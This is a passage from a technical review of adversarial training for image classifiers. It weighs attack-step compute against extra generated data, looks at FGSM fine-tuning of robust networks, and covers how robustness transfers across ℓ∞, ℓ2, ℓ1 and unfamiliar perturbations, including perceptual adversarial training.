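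This overstates the saving, because an attack pass takes less computation than a training pass. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count everything in forward computations. A backward computation counts as about two forward computations if it produces weight gradients, but only one if it produces just the input gradient. They train with TRADES, which adds computation to the weight update because its loss needs the outputs on both clean and perturbed images. The two-step column below applies their counting method to a shorter attack.

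| Forward computations per example | Ten steps | Two steps | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Clean outputs for the attack | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss and weight update | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 11 | 3 |

By this count, two-step training could use about 2.5 times (27/11) as many examples. A run could grow from 30 million examples to 74 million, or a network from 53 million weights to 130 million.

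### How much robustness would that buy?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using 238 runs. Their networks had 6 million to 316 million weights and trained on 5 million to 100 million generated images, almost always seeing each image only once.

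They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). This compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. One of their laws is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B'}{D^{0.23}}+E',\qquad B'=\frac{9.89}{(1+\text{FID})^{0.28}},\qquad E'=0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training examples. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The third, $E'$, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images of that quality.

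A second fit converts loss into robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, as $1.2575-0.7496\,L$. Combining the two formulas gives an estimate of the gain from using 2.5 times as many examples. With the best images that Bartoldson and colleagues generated (FID 1.65), accuracy would rise by 3.0 points if the original run used 5 million examples, 2.0 points if it used 30 million and 1.5 points if it used 100 million. Making a network of 53 million weights 2.5 times larger instead would add 1.4 points.

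The 1.6-point loss from using the weaker attack is less certain, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured it on a small network without generated images. On SVHN they measured a gap of 4.8 points, which is more than the extra images would add in any of these cases if the CIFAR-10 law held there. Extra images also may not prevent two-step training from collapsing at larger radii.

The estimate also assumes that the scaling law holds for two-step training, which Bartoldson and colleagues didn't test. They copied their attack from an earlier record-setting method and used ten steps of 2/255 in every run. They call ten steps common practice and cite four earlier papers that used the same number. Their work therefore shows how to divide compute between the network and the data, but not how much to use on the attack. Repeating some of the runs with two and five steps would answer that.

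### What better allocation achieved

Dividing the compute differently between network size and training data helped even with the attack fixed. According to all of Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws, the earlier record holder, a network of 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. They matched its robustness with 20% fewer training operations. With about the same training compute as the larger network, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, roughly a point higher.

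A smaller network is also faster to use after training. One study estimates that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, because extra examples make up for the missing weights. The study's most robust network had 366 million weights, was trained on 500 million examples, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy.

The gains from more compute of this kind are limited, however. The fitted formulas level off at about 90% robust accuracy even with perfect images, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors.

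Part of the limit may come from the test itself. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the perturbation had hidden the original object or made it look like another class, such as a horse that looked like a dog.

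These images break the assumption that an allowed perturbation never changes the true class. The ten-step training attack also breaks it in the one example that Bartoldson and colleagues show. A stronger attack on such images would teach the network a wrong label, but the researchers did not measure how often this happens in training. The human test was also small, and its participants worked on the project.

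### Does compute help robustness less than ordinary accuracy?

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, did vary the number of attack steps. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 steps, and also varied the network size, the loss, the activation function and the length of training. Some runs added a million generated images. They then took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute and fitted the curve

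$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times(\text{compute})^{0.01}.$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}\approx1.023$, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. The exponent is rounded, and a true value between 0.005 and 0.015 would give a gain of 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points.

Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that compute helps robustness much less than it helps ordinary accuracy. But they didn't train any ordinary networks for comparison, and rely instead on a general statement that ordinary training improves faster. Their conclusion is plausible, but their experiments show only that robustness grows slowly with compute.

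Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts a larger gain. For a network of 53 million weights trained on 30 million examples, ten times as much compute, divided evenly between network size and number of examples, would add about 4 points. The difference probably comes from the data. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million generated images, so most of their extra compute went into larger networks, longer training and more attack steps, while Bartoldson and colleagues added new images as compute grew. Debenedetti and colleagues also note that robustness improved faster with compute when they used generated images.

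One study trained a separate model to predict a network's robustness from its settings. The three most useful settings were whether training included generated images, which loss it used and how many weights the network had; the number of attack steps wasn't among them. This is weak evidence against using more compute for the attack, because most configurations ran only once and the importance of a setting depends on the range tested. The study also failed to reproduce an earlier paper's result with the same settings, reaching 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%.

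### Why more images help

A robust classifier can't use every pattern that an ordinary one can. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) shows this with an artificial problem. Each example has many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign gives the class. The large features also determine the class, but through a rule with no pattern.

An ordinary classifier can rely on the tiny feature alone. An attacker can erase that feature with a tiny perturbation, so a robust classifier must learn the arbitrary rule that links the large features to the label, one combination at a time. With 22 large binary features there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, so the robust classifier can only guess on the rest.

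CIFAR-10 has a similar but less extreme property. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions along which the images vary most, which left about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still classified about 85% of test images correctly. The faint patterns that remain are useful to an ordinary network, but a small perturbation can overwrite them.

They also measured the effect of data while holding compute constant, doubling the number of epochs each time they halved the training set. Doubling the amount of data raised robust accuracy by about 5 points, whereas adding compute without data helped much less and soon levelled off. The design of these networks guarantees robustness to small ℓ2 perturbations, and they train without any attack, so the 5-point gain may not carry over to adversarial training. But because no attack was used, the need for data isn't just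 a side effect of weak attacks.

Real labelled images are scarce, so researchers generate synthetic ones. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained generative models on only the original training set and added the generated images to it. This greatly narrowed the robustness gap to networks trained with extra real photographs. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, also from 2021, reports that generated images helped about as much as making the network ten times larger.

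An ordinary classifier supplies the labels for many of these images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for the images to help:

- The labelling classifier is accurate enough.
- The generator rarely produces images that happen to fool that classifier.
- The generator produces realistic images often enough.

Better generators then brought further gains. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) switched to a newer diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it in stages. Their networks, trained without outside photographs, reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Bartoldson and colleagues later matched this record with less compute.

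Under the scaling law, even with unlimited images and a network of unlimited size, accuracy would level off at about 70% for images with an FID of 14.26 and at about 84% for better images with an FID of 1.65. Someone with poor images would therefore gain more from a better generator than from a longer training run. The generator needs compute too, but Debenedetti and colleagues consider the amount negligible next to adversarial training, and many training runs can share the same images.

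### Do generated images inflate the scores?

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust classifiers on standard test images. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that large collections of generated images include some that are much more similar to the test images than anything in the original training set. The test images with the closest matches also benefited most from training on generated images. Training on a small fraction of the collection, such as the 1% most similar to the test images, gave robustness comparable to training on all of it.

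If the generated training images include near-copies of test images, networks may do well partly because they trained on those copies. The gain would then overstate their robustness to other kinds of images, and using compute on generated images would improve robustness less than the leaderboard suggests.

The similarity between generated and test images doesn't necessarily make the comparison unfair. A generator trained only on the training set has no access to the test images, so any resemblance comes from learning what CIFAR-10 pictures look like in general. A very large collection of real photographs from the same source would also contain close matches. The experiment with the most similar 1% shows that closeness matters, but selecting those images requires the test set, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

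Earlier evidence also suggests that near-copies explain only part of the improvement. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic images, drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, improved robustness. Prach and Lampert found large gains from adding real images rather than generated ones. Neither result shows how much of the improvement at 50 million generated images comes from near-copies. A test on newly collected photographs, chosen to differ from the generated ones, would be more informative.

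When comparing attacks, the simplest precaution is to give every method the same images or, as the FastAT Benchmark does, to exclude generated images.

### Fine-tuning a network that is already robust

Another way to save compute is to start from a network that someone else has trained. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) tested whether one-step attacks are safe in this setting. They took two image classifiers already adversarially trained on ImageNet, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, and fine-tuned them on five smaller datasets with either plain FGSM or PGD-7.

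The table shows their results for Swin-B, averaged over four ways of fine-tuning. The middle columns give the robust accuracy of FGSM training minus that of PGD-7 training, in percentage points, with both measured under PGD-10.

| Dataset | Difference at 4/255 | Difference at 8/255 | PGD-7 (minutes) | FGSM (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | −0.35 | −1.04 | 776 | 192 |
| Stanford Dogs | +0.33 | −1.15 | 380 | 94 |
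| Oxford Flowers102 | −0.40 | −1.10 | 41 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.85 | −2.08 | 792 | 195 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.67 | −1.60 | 792 | 195 |

FGSM took a quarter of the time and lost 0.39 points on average at 4/255 and 1.39 at 8/255. It was also slightly more accurate on clean images. Catastrophic overfitting didn't occur at either radius, even though plain FGSM often collapses at 8/255 when training starts from scratch. Adding a random start or the GradAlign penalty didn't improve results on Caltech256, and GradAlign took 51% longer.

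FGSM training still had problems at larger radii when Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned all the weights. On Caltech256, it began to overfit at 12/255, and at 16/255 the resulting model was 10 points less robust than one trained with PGD. Retraining only the final layer remained stable up to 32/255. They suggest that changing fewer weights makes the network less free to learn the distorted loss that makes FGSM fail.

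Zhao and Bagchi report the highest PGD-10 test accuracy reached during each run, which could hide a later collapse, although their accuracy curves for the final-layer runs show none. They ran AutoAttack on only two of the datasets, with 1,000 images each, and the average gap there was at most 0.5 points. The starting networks were already robust from earlier adversarial training, which took compute of its own, so the experiments don't show that FGSM would be stable when fine-tuning an ordinary network.

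The choice of which weights to fine-tune can matter far more than the choice of attack. On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, fine-tuning all of Swin-B's weights with PGD-7 reached 24.48% robust accuracy. Fine-tuning only the final layer and the biases (the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum) with FGSM reached 35.86%. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning all the weights worked best instead. Four FGSM runs take about as long as one PGD-7 run, so it is better to try all four ways of fine-tuning with FGSM than to run PGD-7 once on a poor choice of weights.

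### Cheap attacks for most of a large run

The same reasoning applies to training on very large image collections. AdvXL, a 2024 framework for large-scale adversarial training, uses attacks that need little compute for most of the run. If 90% of the examples needed only a one-step attack and the rest a ten-step attack, the average would be 2.9 passes per example, compared with 11 if every example used the ten-step attack.

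Zhao and Bagchi's experiments offer some support for putting the strong attack last. On Stanford Dogs, they fine-tuned the final layer and then all the weights. Using FGSM for the first stage and PGD-7 for the second gave 37.35% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the reverse order gave 35.47% in almost the same time. Using PGD-7 for both stages took 61% longer and reached 36.56%. These differences are small and come from one dataset, but they fit the earlier suggestion that the accuracy of the attack matters mainly late in training.

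Scaling up training data is harder on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, note that earlier attempts to add generated images to ImageNet training brought limited improvements. In their own runs, the loss oscillated and led to overfitting, so they had to change the training strategy. The trade-off between attack steps and extra images on CIFAR-10 may therefore not hold for ImageNet.

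### What the leading networks use

Most of the top results still come from training with ten-step attacks. In April 2026, RobustBench ranked Wang and colleagues' network, which was trained this way, first on CIFAR-100, with 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse, which modifies that same network after training, ranked second. It scored higher under AutoAttack, at 44.78%, but an attack adapted to the modification lowered this to 42.25%.

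On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues also used ten attack steps to reach 73.71%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used ten for its new results too, along with up to 50 million generated images and the diffusion model's internal representations. Because all these networks were trained with the same number of steps, their scores can't show whether ten steps were worth the compute.

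## Does training on one kind of perturbation protect against others?

Training on one kind of perturbation usually protects against other attack algorithms that search the same set of changes. It protects partly against larger changes and other norms, and sometimes hardly at all against changes such as rotation. A new attack can differ from the training attack in four ways:

- It searches the same threat model with a different algorithm.
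- It uses the same norm with a larger radius.
- It uses a different norm.
- It makes a change that no norm describes well, such as rotating or recolouring the image, adding fog, or altering it through JPEG compression.

### Other algorithms and larger radii

Training on a strong attack also protects well against other attack algorithms. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, for example, lost only about three points under AutoAttack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that on MNIST, training on gradient-based ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks likewise seemed to give real robustness in that norm, even against attacks that use only the network's decisions. Protection does not carry over when the training attack is too weak, as in catastrophic overfitting.

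A network trained to resist perturbations up to a given radius also resists smaller ones, because the larger set includes them. Beyond the training radius, accuracy falls steadily. Teymourian and colleagues trained a network with PGD at 8/255, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with PGD-10 at 16/255. At a radius of about 16/255, the first network was only about half as accurate as the second, although the networks and tests differ.

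### How the norms overlap

For a change $\delta$ to an image with $n$ entries,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\ \le\ \|\delta\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 each allow changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 entries of an image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit, but the change has a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx1.74$, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker can change only 254 entries by that much, but can instead change a single entry by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

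The overlap is also lopsided. An ℓ2 radius of 1 includes every change of up to $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 4.6/255, per entry, which is more than half the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. But that ℓ∞ radius includes all changes only up to an ℓ2 length of 8/255, or about 0.03. We should therefore expect ℓ2 training to protect against ℓ∞ attacks better than ℓ∞ training protects against ℓ2 attacks.

### Training on one norm and testing on another

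Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether training on one kind of perturbation protects against others, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. They used AutoAttack with an L∞ radius of 8/255 and an L2 radius of 1, as well as a spatial attack, which warps the image slightly, and a recolouring attack.

| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recolouring |
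|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% |

As expected, ℓ2 training transfers better. The ℓ2-trained network is 9.5 points behind the ℓ∞-trained one under the ℓ∞ attack, whereas the ℓ∞-trained network is 28.6 points behind under the ℓ2 attack.

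The difference was larger on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 55.7% under ℓ∞ attacks and 3.7% under ℓ2 attacks, while the ℓ2-trained network scored 46.1% under ℓ∞ attacks and 41.0% under ℓ2 attacks. The larger images may explain this. A perturbation's ℓ2 norm can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times its ℓ∞ norm, where $n$ is the number of entries in the image, and $\sqrt{n}$ is about seven times as large for a typical ImageNet picture as for a CIFAR-10 one.

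A network can also become robust to changes well outside the set it trained on, so overlap doesn't fully explain transfer. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on either ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 or ℓ1 changes of up to 7.84. That set of ℓ1 changes includes all ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.65/255, yet the ℓ1-trained network had 53.4% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack at 4/255, compared with 71.0% for the ℓ∞-trained one. Transfer in the other direction was again worse. Their averages imply that the ℓ∞-trained network scored about 19% under the ℓ1 attack, compared with 66.2% for the ℓ1-trained one.

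A network can also learn a defence that works for only one norm. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained MNIST network scored 11.3% under ℓ2 attacks of radius 2, hardly better than the 8.5% of an undefended network. When they inspected its first layer, they found filters that output zero unless a pixel's value exceeds the training radius of 0.3. Most pixels in MNIST are black, so an ℓ∞ attacker can't get most of them past this threshold. An ℓ2 attacker can, since a radius of 2 is enough to turn four black pixels completely white. (The filters also mask the gradients that an ℓ2 attack would follow.)

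*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) still lists poor transfer between norms as one of two major limitations of adversarial training, along with the loss of clean accuracy. One response is to train on perturbations from several norms together, as Maini, Wong and Kolter did in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019).

### A problem in which two kinds of robustness exclude each other

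Better training might remove the conflict between norms, unless the data causes it. Tramèr and Boneh constructed an artificial classification problem in which the data causes this conflict.

Each example belongs to class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$ with equal probability. The input has one strong entry and $d$ weak ones:

- The strong entry $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise.
- Each weak entry $x_1,\dots,x_d$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant.

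The weak entries together predict the class well, even though each one alone is almost uninformative. Suppose $d=10{,}000$, $\alpha=2$ and $p_0=0.95$, so that $\eta=0.02$. The sum of the weak entries then has a mean of $200y$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the class 97.7% of the time.

The ℓ∞ attacker may change every entry by $2\eta=0.04$, and the ℓ1 attacker may make changes that add up to 2. The table gives the accuracy of two simple classifiers, one using only the strong entry and the other only the sum of the weak ones.

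| Classifier uses | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 0.04 | ℓ1 attack, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong entry | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak entries | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The ℓ∞ attacker can shift the sum of the weak entries by 400, while the ℓ1 attacker can shift it by only 2. However, the ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong entry, which the ℓ∞ attacker can barely move.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier does well against both. At these radii, the average of its two error rates is at least 1/2, which is no better than giving every input the same label. The following argument shows why:

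1. Take an example of class +1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker lower each weak entry by $2\eta$. The weak entries now have the distribution of class −1, while the strong entry still has that of class +1.
2. Take an example of class −1 and let the ℓ1 attacker reverse the sign of the strong entry, which uses exactly the allowed 2. The strong entry now has the distribution of class +1, while the weak entries still have that of class −1.
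3. The two altered examples now have the same distribution, but their correct labels differ. A classifier can't tell them apart, so its error rates on the two add up to 1.
4. Swapping the classes gives another pair of error rates that add up to 1. The four error rates therefore average 1/2, and a stronger attack could only raise them.

They proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations or shifts. Here the entries form a grid, and rotating or shifting the picture can put the strong entry in any of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. A classifier that relies on the strong entry may fail when that entry moves, and one that ignores all $N$ positions must rely on the weak entries, which an ℓ∞ attacker can overwrite. The average error is therefore at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt N$.

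These theorems show that the data alone can make two kinds of robustness incompatible, however good the network or the training, but they don't show that photographs are like this. In the artificial problem, every useful entry is vulnerable to one attacker or the other. People can still recognise the objects in attacked photographs, which suggests that photographs contain features that survive both attackers. The conflict also depends on the radii. If the ℓ1 radius were below 1, the classifier that uses only the strong entry would resist both attackers.

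Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data, but suggest that real networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that behave somewhat like these entries. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that the conflict is only partial, since the ℓ1-trained network classified 53.1% of images correctly under both the ℓ1 and the ℓ∞ attack, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

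### Rotation, fog and other unfamiliar changes

The CIFAR-10 results for rotation seem to fit the theorem much more closely. Tramèr and Boneh rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels, trying all the small rotations and shifts to find the worst. An undefended network scored 5.9% under this attack. Their averages imply about 9% for the ℓ∞-trained network and about 83% for one trained on rotations and shifts. The network trained on rotations and shifts scored 0.0% under the ℓ∞ attack.

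ℓ∞ training does help against recolouring. In Laidlaw and colleagues' table, it raised accuracy under the recolouring attack from 0.4% to 54.5%. This is probably because a slight recolouring changes many entries by a small amount, much as an ℓ∞ attack does, while even a small rotation can completely change entries near an edge.

To measure protection against unfamiliar attacks more broadly, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. It holds back six attacks from training. One is an ordinary ℓ1 attack, and the others are:

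- Elastic, which warps the image.
- JPEG, which alters the frequency values that a JPEG file stores.
- Fog and Snow, which simulate weather.
- Gabor, which covers the image with a striped noise pattern.

Each attack optimises its own settings, such as the brightness of the snowflakes, to cause an error. The score for attack $A$ adds up the network's accuracy at six sizes $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_6$ and compares it with the best accuracy that training on $A$ itself achieved:

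$$100\times\frac{\sum_{k}\text{accuracy}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k}\text{best accuracy}(A,\epsilon_k)}.$$

A score of 50 therefore means half the accuracy of a specialist, not 50% accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 with ten-step attacks. The table shows some of their results, with ℓ2 radii converted to a brightness scale of 0 to 1.

| Training attack and radius | Clean accuracy | Score, ℓ∞ | Score, ℓ2 | Mean score, six held-back attacks |
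|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Training on either norm helps considerably, but increasing the ℓ∞ radius eventually makes transfer worse. As the radius grows from 8/255 to 32/255, the ℓ∞ score rises by 5.5 while the mean score on the held-back attacks falls by 10.4. Someone who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would conclude that the network had become more robust.

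These scores make transfer look better than Laidlaw and colleagues' results do. Kang and colleagues averaged over small and large perturbations, and an ℓ2-trained network that resists small Elastic distortions can fail on large ones. Their attacks also target one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error.

### Is ℓ2 training really the better general defence?

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023) rebuilt the benchmark in a later version of the same paper, a draft of which was titled *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023). The new version of the benchmark uses the full ImageNet and eight main attacks, and reports plain accuracy instead of a normalised score. Its new attacks include Wood, which overlays rings like wood grain; Glitch, which shifts the colours within horizontal bars; Kaleidoscope, which adds coloured polygons;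 and Pixel, which makes the image blocky.

They recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline because a ResNet-50 averaged 13.9% accuracy over the eight attacks with ℓ2 training and 10.0% with ℓ∞ training. The results for individual attacks give some reason to be more cautious about this recommendation.

| Test attack | No adversarial training | ℓ∞ training, 8/255 | ℓ2 training, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
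| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The whole advantage of ℓ2 training comes from the JPEG attack. Without it, the ℓ∞-trained network averages 10.4% and the ℓ2-trained one 10.2%. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training led by 45.8% to 41.5% with the original training images, but the two were nearly equal (51.2% and 51.5%) when Kaufmann and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images with smaller radii. Laidlaw and colleagues' ImageNet-100 results are more favourable to ℓ2 training, which scored 22.8% under the spatial attack, against 4.6% for ℓ∞ training. ℓ2 training therefore seems a reasonable default when the attack is unknown, but its benefit depends heavily on which attacks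 are tested.

Neither kind of training helps much against Kaleidoscope or Gabor, which cover parts of the image with new patterns. Using a better network helps more. DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabelled images without adversarial training, scored 46.2% under Kaleidoscope and 29.9% under Gabor. It averaged about 27% over the eight attacks, the best result in the benchmark. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, had zero accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 but averaged 19.2% over the eight unfamiliar attacks, more than an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50.

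Adversarial training still helps modern networks. A smaller ConvNeXt trained on ℓ∞ perturbations averaged 22.3%, while an ordinarily trained one of about the same size averaged 9.7%. Adversarial training also combines well with PixMix, a method that mixes training images with other pictures such as fractals. On CIFAR-10, PixMix alone averaged 15.0% and ℓ∞ training at 8/255 averaged 41.4%, but the two together reached 47.4% and improved clean accuracy by nearly three points. Mixing images takes very little computation compared with an attack, so adding PixMix is an efficient way to broaden a network's robustness.

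### The choice of starting network

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines how the starting network affects transfer when training data are scarce. The study fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, five of everyday photographs and one of satellite images. It used three ways of fine-tuning and two losses, the ordinary adversarial loss and TRADES, for a total of 1,440 runs. Every run trained on ten-step ℓ∞ perturbations at 4/255.

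The tests covered 23 kinds of perturbation. Twelve came from running AutoAttack's four attacks in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, and the other 11 were ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise, snow and JPEG compression, with no attacker choosing the worst case. The ℓ∞ attacks used the same radius as training, so they don't test transfer to an unfamiliar threat model.

The best network was a ConvNeXt with 80 to 90 million weights, pretrained on a large labelled version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned with TRADES for 50 epochs. Its accuracy averaged 66% over the six datasets and five test conditions (clean images, the three norms and the corruptions). On two of the datasets, the best networks exceeded 80% in every condition, so good transfer is possible, at least at these radii and on fairly easy datasets.

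Starting from an adversarially trained network worked best when fine-tuning was brief or changed only the final layer. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning all the weights, the best such network ranked only ninth.

Networks that ranked high in one test condition usually ranked high in the others. The average rank correlation was 0.80 across all the networks, 0.85 among large ones and 0.61 among small ones. But rank correlation depends only on the networks' order, so it can be high even if every network loses most of its accuracy when the norm changes. The study also has no runs without adversarial training, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from the ℓ∞ perturbations and how much the pretrained network already had.

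### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a norm. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), trains on any change that is small under a learned measure of visual distance. If that measure matches human vision, PAT's threat model should include most subtle attacks, whether they add noise, warp the image or change its colours.

The measure is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). To compare two images, software runs both through an image classifier, collects the outputs of the internal layers, rescales them and takes the Euclidean distance:

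$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of rescaled outputs for image $x$. Laidlaw and colleagues checked this against human judgement by showing people pairs of images for one second each and asking whether they differed. Across seven kinds of attack at three sizes, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people judged different. This was with AlexNet, an older image classifier, as the measuring network.

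The set of images within a given LPIPS distance has a complicated shape, so projecting onto it is difficult. The attack used in training instead maximises

$$\max_{i\ne y}\big(z_i(x')-z_y(x')\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,x')-\epsilon\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class. The second term is zero while the image stays within the allowed distance $\epsilon$ and grows once it goes beyond. A full attack also searches for the best $\lambda$ and makes sure that the final image is within the limit. The training version skips both steps to save time, so it sometimes trains on images slightly outside the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues describe PAT as nearly as fast as ordinary multi-step adversarial training, and say that it took a quarter of the time of training on four separate attacks.

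PAT improved union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a set. On ImageNet-100, with ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, spatial and recolouring attacks, it reached 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. On CIFAR-10, with four attacks, the version that measures distance with AlexNet reached 27.8%, compared with 4.0% for ℓ2 training and 1.0% for ℓ∞ training. Under the spatial attack alone, that version had 64.5% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the network trained on that attack.

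But the same CIFAR-10 network had only 71.6% clean accuracy, about 15 points lower than the ℓ∞-trained network's, and its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack was 28.7% instead of 49.0%. A version of PAT that measures distance with the classifier's own layers had 82.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% union accuracy. PAT therefore makes sense when the kind of attack is unknown, but it is a poor choice when the attacker is limited to small ℓ∞ changes.

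PAT's lead was much smaller in later tests where other researchers chose the attacks. On a 100-class version of their benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 26.2% for PAT and 22.6% for the best network trained on a single norm. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own tests on attacks that each network hadn't trained on, PAT led ℓ2 training by about 15 points.

PAT is also weak within its own threat model. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest perceptual attack reduced their best networks to 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. LPIPS is also computed by a neural network, which adversarial perturbations can mislead. *R-LPIPS* (2023) replaces it with a more robust version and finds PAT "highly vulnerable" to attacks limited by the new measure. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from a more generous limit, however, because the same distance under two different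 measures doesn't allow equally large changes.

### Do one-step and multi-step training transfer equally well?

None of these studies trains the same network once with a one-step attack and once with a multi-step attack, then compares how well the two versions resist an unfamiliar kind of perturbation. Kang and colleagues used at least ten steps throughout, as did *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

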